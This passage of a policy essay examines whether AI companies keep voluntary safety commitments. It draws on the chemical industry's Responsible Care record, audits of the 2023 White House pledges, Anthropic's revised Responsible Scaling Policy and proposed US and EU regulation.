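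Even if the delay itself raised the price, investors may not have been rewarding safety. 정 reports a view in the market that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. But a delay can also be a sign of strength, because a company that feared its rivals would be unlikely to offer one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Training later also postpones some of the computing costs that had pushed Anthropic into an operating loss.

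### What investors were being asked to give up

The six-week delay may have done Anthropic little commercial harm. Anthropic put off the start of one large training run, while its smaller-scale research continued and its rivals kept working. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If so, it may not slow Anthropic's useful products by much more, and investors would have had little reason to sell.

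The estimate comes from a model and could be badly wrong. It also does not measure profit. A company could lose a major customer by releasing a product six weeks late, even if the delay barely changed when the world reached dangerous AI. But the estimate suggests that the market's response to this delay is a poor guide to its response to one long enough to reduce the danger substantially.

The share price is evidence against the prediction that investors would dump the shares of any AI company that put safety ahead of speed. If the delay had caused a 5 percent fall, the day's other news would have had to raise the shares by about 20 percent, after allowing for the Nasdaq, to hide it. That would be a large rise, though hardly impossible for a share that had just risen 11 percent without any such announcement. The price can't show whether investors will pay for caution in general, or whether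 the delay made anyone safer.

A longer delay to a finished model would be more informative if a company whose shares had traded for at least several months announced it on a day with little other news. Researchers could then track the share price minute by minute and see whether rivals' shares rose as the company's own fell.

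## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary, and the company could have cancelled it. Most AI safety promises are also voluntary commitments, which no law requires and the company can revise. The chemical industry adopted a similar pledge in 1989, and researchers have since measured what its members did.

### The chemical industry's pledge

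In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt the reputations of careful ones. The industry's American trade association responded by requiring all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

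The programme covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for failing.

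King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

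Companies that joined the programme polluted more than others of their size and type. They did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed members' improvement.

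The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the pledge had not caused. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

Later research supports a mixed verdict. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants until 2001 and found that joining the programme increased pollution, after correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that joining reduced accidents. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme therefore seems to have worked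 better where members would have borne the harm themselves, as the conditional view predicts.

### Why careless companies sign

Suppose signing a pledge earns a company $5 million a year in goodwill. Keeping the pledge would cost a clean company $1 million and a dirty one $20 million. If outsiders can't tell who keeps the pledge, the dirty company can sign, change nothing and still earn the $5 million. Once the public learns that such companies have signed, the goodwill falls for everyone, just as the price of good used cars falls in Akerlof's market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

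Suppose an inspector has a one in four chance of catching a cheat. A penalty of more than $20 million would then make cheating unprofitable. The dirty company still wouldn't clean up, because it would lose $15 million a year by keeping the pledge and nothing by staying out. Penalties can therefore make a signature credible, but a voluntary scheme can't bind companies that refuse to sign.

The American nuclear industry's programme was backed by a regulator. King and Lenox report that the industry's inspectors twice gave the government their findings about a member, and in one case the government ordered a shutdown. King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and often use independent inspectors. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005, according to *Third Party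 Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight safety commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.

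The scores below come from Wang and colleagues. The last column is a rough judgement of what each promise costs.

| Promise | Average score | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 100% | Low |
| Report what the model can do | 100% | Low |
| Share safety information with other companies | 56% | Medium |
| Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% | Low |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | High |
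| Share non-public safety information with the government | 13% | Medium |
| Give a trust and safety team real resources or authority | 13% | High |

(Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent for protecting model weights, but the individual companies' scores imply 17.)

Companies did best on promises that cost little, such as describing a model's abilities, which also helps to sell it. But rewards for finding faults are cheap too, and half the companies showed no evidence of offering them. Expensive promises may also be harder to check. A company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how, and most of the 16 companies had never promised to publish such details. Secrecy can't fully explain the missing evidence, though, because at least one company published evidence on each of the three security questions.

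The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway still gets full marks for testing them.

In the newest independent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The best grade for sharing information was a B+. The best grade for preparing to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival was a D+, according to the institute's summary. Such preparation is much harder than sharing information and brings in little revenue.

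### Promises that became expensive

AI companies did not keep several promises once they became costly. In 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent of computing power it had pledged to safety research the year before. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. It also found that companies that once banned military use of their models now seek defence work.

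The clearest exception is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company kept its two limits even though it risked losing its military contract and being blacklisted. Those limits were specific and public, so Anthropic's staff and users would have noticed immediately if it had given in. A promise to pause at some future level of danger is vaguer, and a company can withdraw it before anyone knows whether danger has reached that level.

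### Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

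In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the stronger filters and security that its policy by then required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. But that month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level of capability came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.

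Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger line, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The federal government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

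Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument about competition may be right, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is costly, and competition is the main reason it would be. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had cost much. It had found that the safeguards it did adopt came at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

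Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. He adds that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakening of pause pledges across the industry as a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its pledge.

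In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as one it would revise, and it announced the change openly. It could have kept the wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Its openness doesn't help anyone who was relying on the original commitment, though it does help outsiders decide how much to trust future ones.

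### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. These commitments apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or until it loses its lead |
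| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay until it does |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No firm commitment, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last situation is the most worrying, because in the race model a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions. It may also be the most likely. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the safety index gave several companies failing grades.

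Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ most when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI's requirements then stay in force by default, while Anthropic's commitments to delay mostly don't apply. However, OpenAI's approach still allows one careless company to cause safeguards to be loosened elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute also notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisers, so the default depends on those leaders upholding it.

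Conditional promises can be sincere. A company might make its promise conditional because it wants everyone to be careful but would lose badly by being careful alone, or because it wants an excuse. Outsiders could tell which by whether the company helps to create the conditions, for example by letting rivals check its work or supporting a law that would bind it too.

### Who can hold Anthropic to its word

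As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose, but this duty doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. Shares worth $2 million are enough in a listed company, so Anthropic's listing made it easier for a wealthy investor to sue. Someone harmed by Claude who doesn't hold such a stake still can't sue on this ground. When a case is brought, courts generally defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

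The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the board, has more practical power. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, and it must approve the reviewers. But the board decides on changes to the safety policy and only has to consult the trust. If the trustees disliked a change, they could replace directors, but that would be slow and drastic.

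Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to be more or less careful, because the founders control most of the votes. The founders own shares worth a great deal, so how careful the company is depends on how much of that wealth they are willing to give up.

A stock market listing makes it riskier for a company to lie about its safeguards. If Anthropic told investors it had safeguards that it didn't have, they could sue for fraud, and companies caught deceiving investors have lost far more than they paid in fines. But securities law doesn't stop a company from openly announcing that it will do less on safety.

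Staff and critics can also apply pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The same pressure could apply to Anthropic when it retreats. Nolan reports that its November delay came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies. That criticism may have influenced the decision, though Amodei gave other reasons.

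Companies meet some safety goals without enforcement. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it introduced a public list of safety goals that it calls non-binding. One was to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the target, judged the result and had its own reasons to want better filters, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a goal that hurt its business.

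### Proposals to slow down together

In the autumn of 2026, company leaders began to argue publicly for slowing AI development. Amodei's first essay on the subject proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and in October it gave six people from METR this kind of access.

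The White House accord of September 29 called for similar steps across the industry but left companies to carry them out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

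On November 30 Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and limits on the pace of frontier development. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only when safeguards are adequate.

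| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Nothing; already in place |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model | Nothing; Anthropic can end it |
| Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models | Its own progress on misuse filters |
| A 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new model for research into stronger ones | Nothing; Anthropic calls it an experiment |
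| OpenAI's limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Agreement among developers |
| Amodei's speed limit and limits on pace | A new law |
| Cooperation with China | Both governments |

The safety steps companies take alone are mostly short or easy to reverse, while the expensive commitments depend on what others do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on general release that could become an exception. If the filters took a year to fix, Anthropic would have to give up a year of sales from new frontier models or go back on its word. Investors' calm response to the six-week delay doesn't show how they would react to either.

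Competition law is a further problem for agreements between developers. It often forbids rivals from restricting output together, and King and Lenox cite it as one reason the chemical association couldn't punish its members. AI companies would probably need a government's permission to enforce a shared limit.

Developers would also have to agree on what a limit should measure. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. If a model became far more useful without getting better at predicting text, its developer could stay within the limit while the model became more dangerous.

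### How law could change the payoff

Suppose a developer would gain $300 million in profit by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. A $1 million fine would not stop it, even if it were certain to pay. A $1 billion fine would stop it if the chance of paying were above 30 percent. An order that took the model off the market and cost $6 billion in profit would stop it if the chance of such an order were above 5 percent.

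California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, only weakly binds companies to their safety commitments. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore makes it riskier for companies to break their commitments secretly, but it lets them weaken those commitments openly and gives them a reason to promise less from the start.

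The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of those frameworks still lacked measurable limits or independent audits, so the law may have affected companies' published policies more than their conduct.

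An audit is worth little if the auditor fears losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant; the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under this system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that had exceeded the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. A government that licensed AI auditors could borrow this design, although smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from a new model.

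Making developers liable for harm to strangers can make safeguards pay for themselves, and regulators don't have to foresee each danger. But liability does little to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would be more than the developer could pay.

Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would go further than California, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

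| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when a model unintentionally harms third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these bills is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal, so Anthropic's lobbying on it will help show whether the company wants the limits it has asked for.

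### The case against compulsion

Compulsory safety work costs the same whether or not it prevents any harm, and it burdens small companies most. If a set of audits costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 40 percent for a startup with $50 million. Established companies could then face less competition, which is the worry behind David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. A law can exempt small developers, as Anthropic recommends, but it would then not cover a small developer that releases a dangerous model.

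A legal minimum can also discourage companies from doing more, as India's spending law did among its most generous large companies. Developers might likewise do only what an official safety test requires, and customers could think a model that passed was safer than it was.

Rules may be out of date before they take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic has published nine versions of its own safety policy in under three years. In April 2026 and again in July, it revised its definition of AI that can automate research because the concept had proved hard to specify. A law that used the first definition would already be out of date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which is how long the whole race lasts in Gan's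 model.

A regulator that could update the rules itself would keep up better, but it would also have more discretion to misuse. An official who could block any model on safety grounds could easily use that power to punish a critic. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism.
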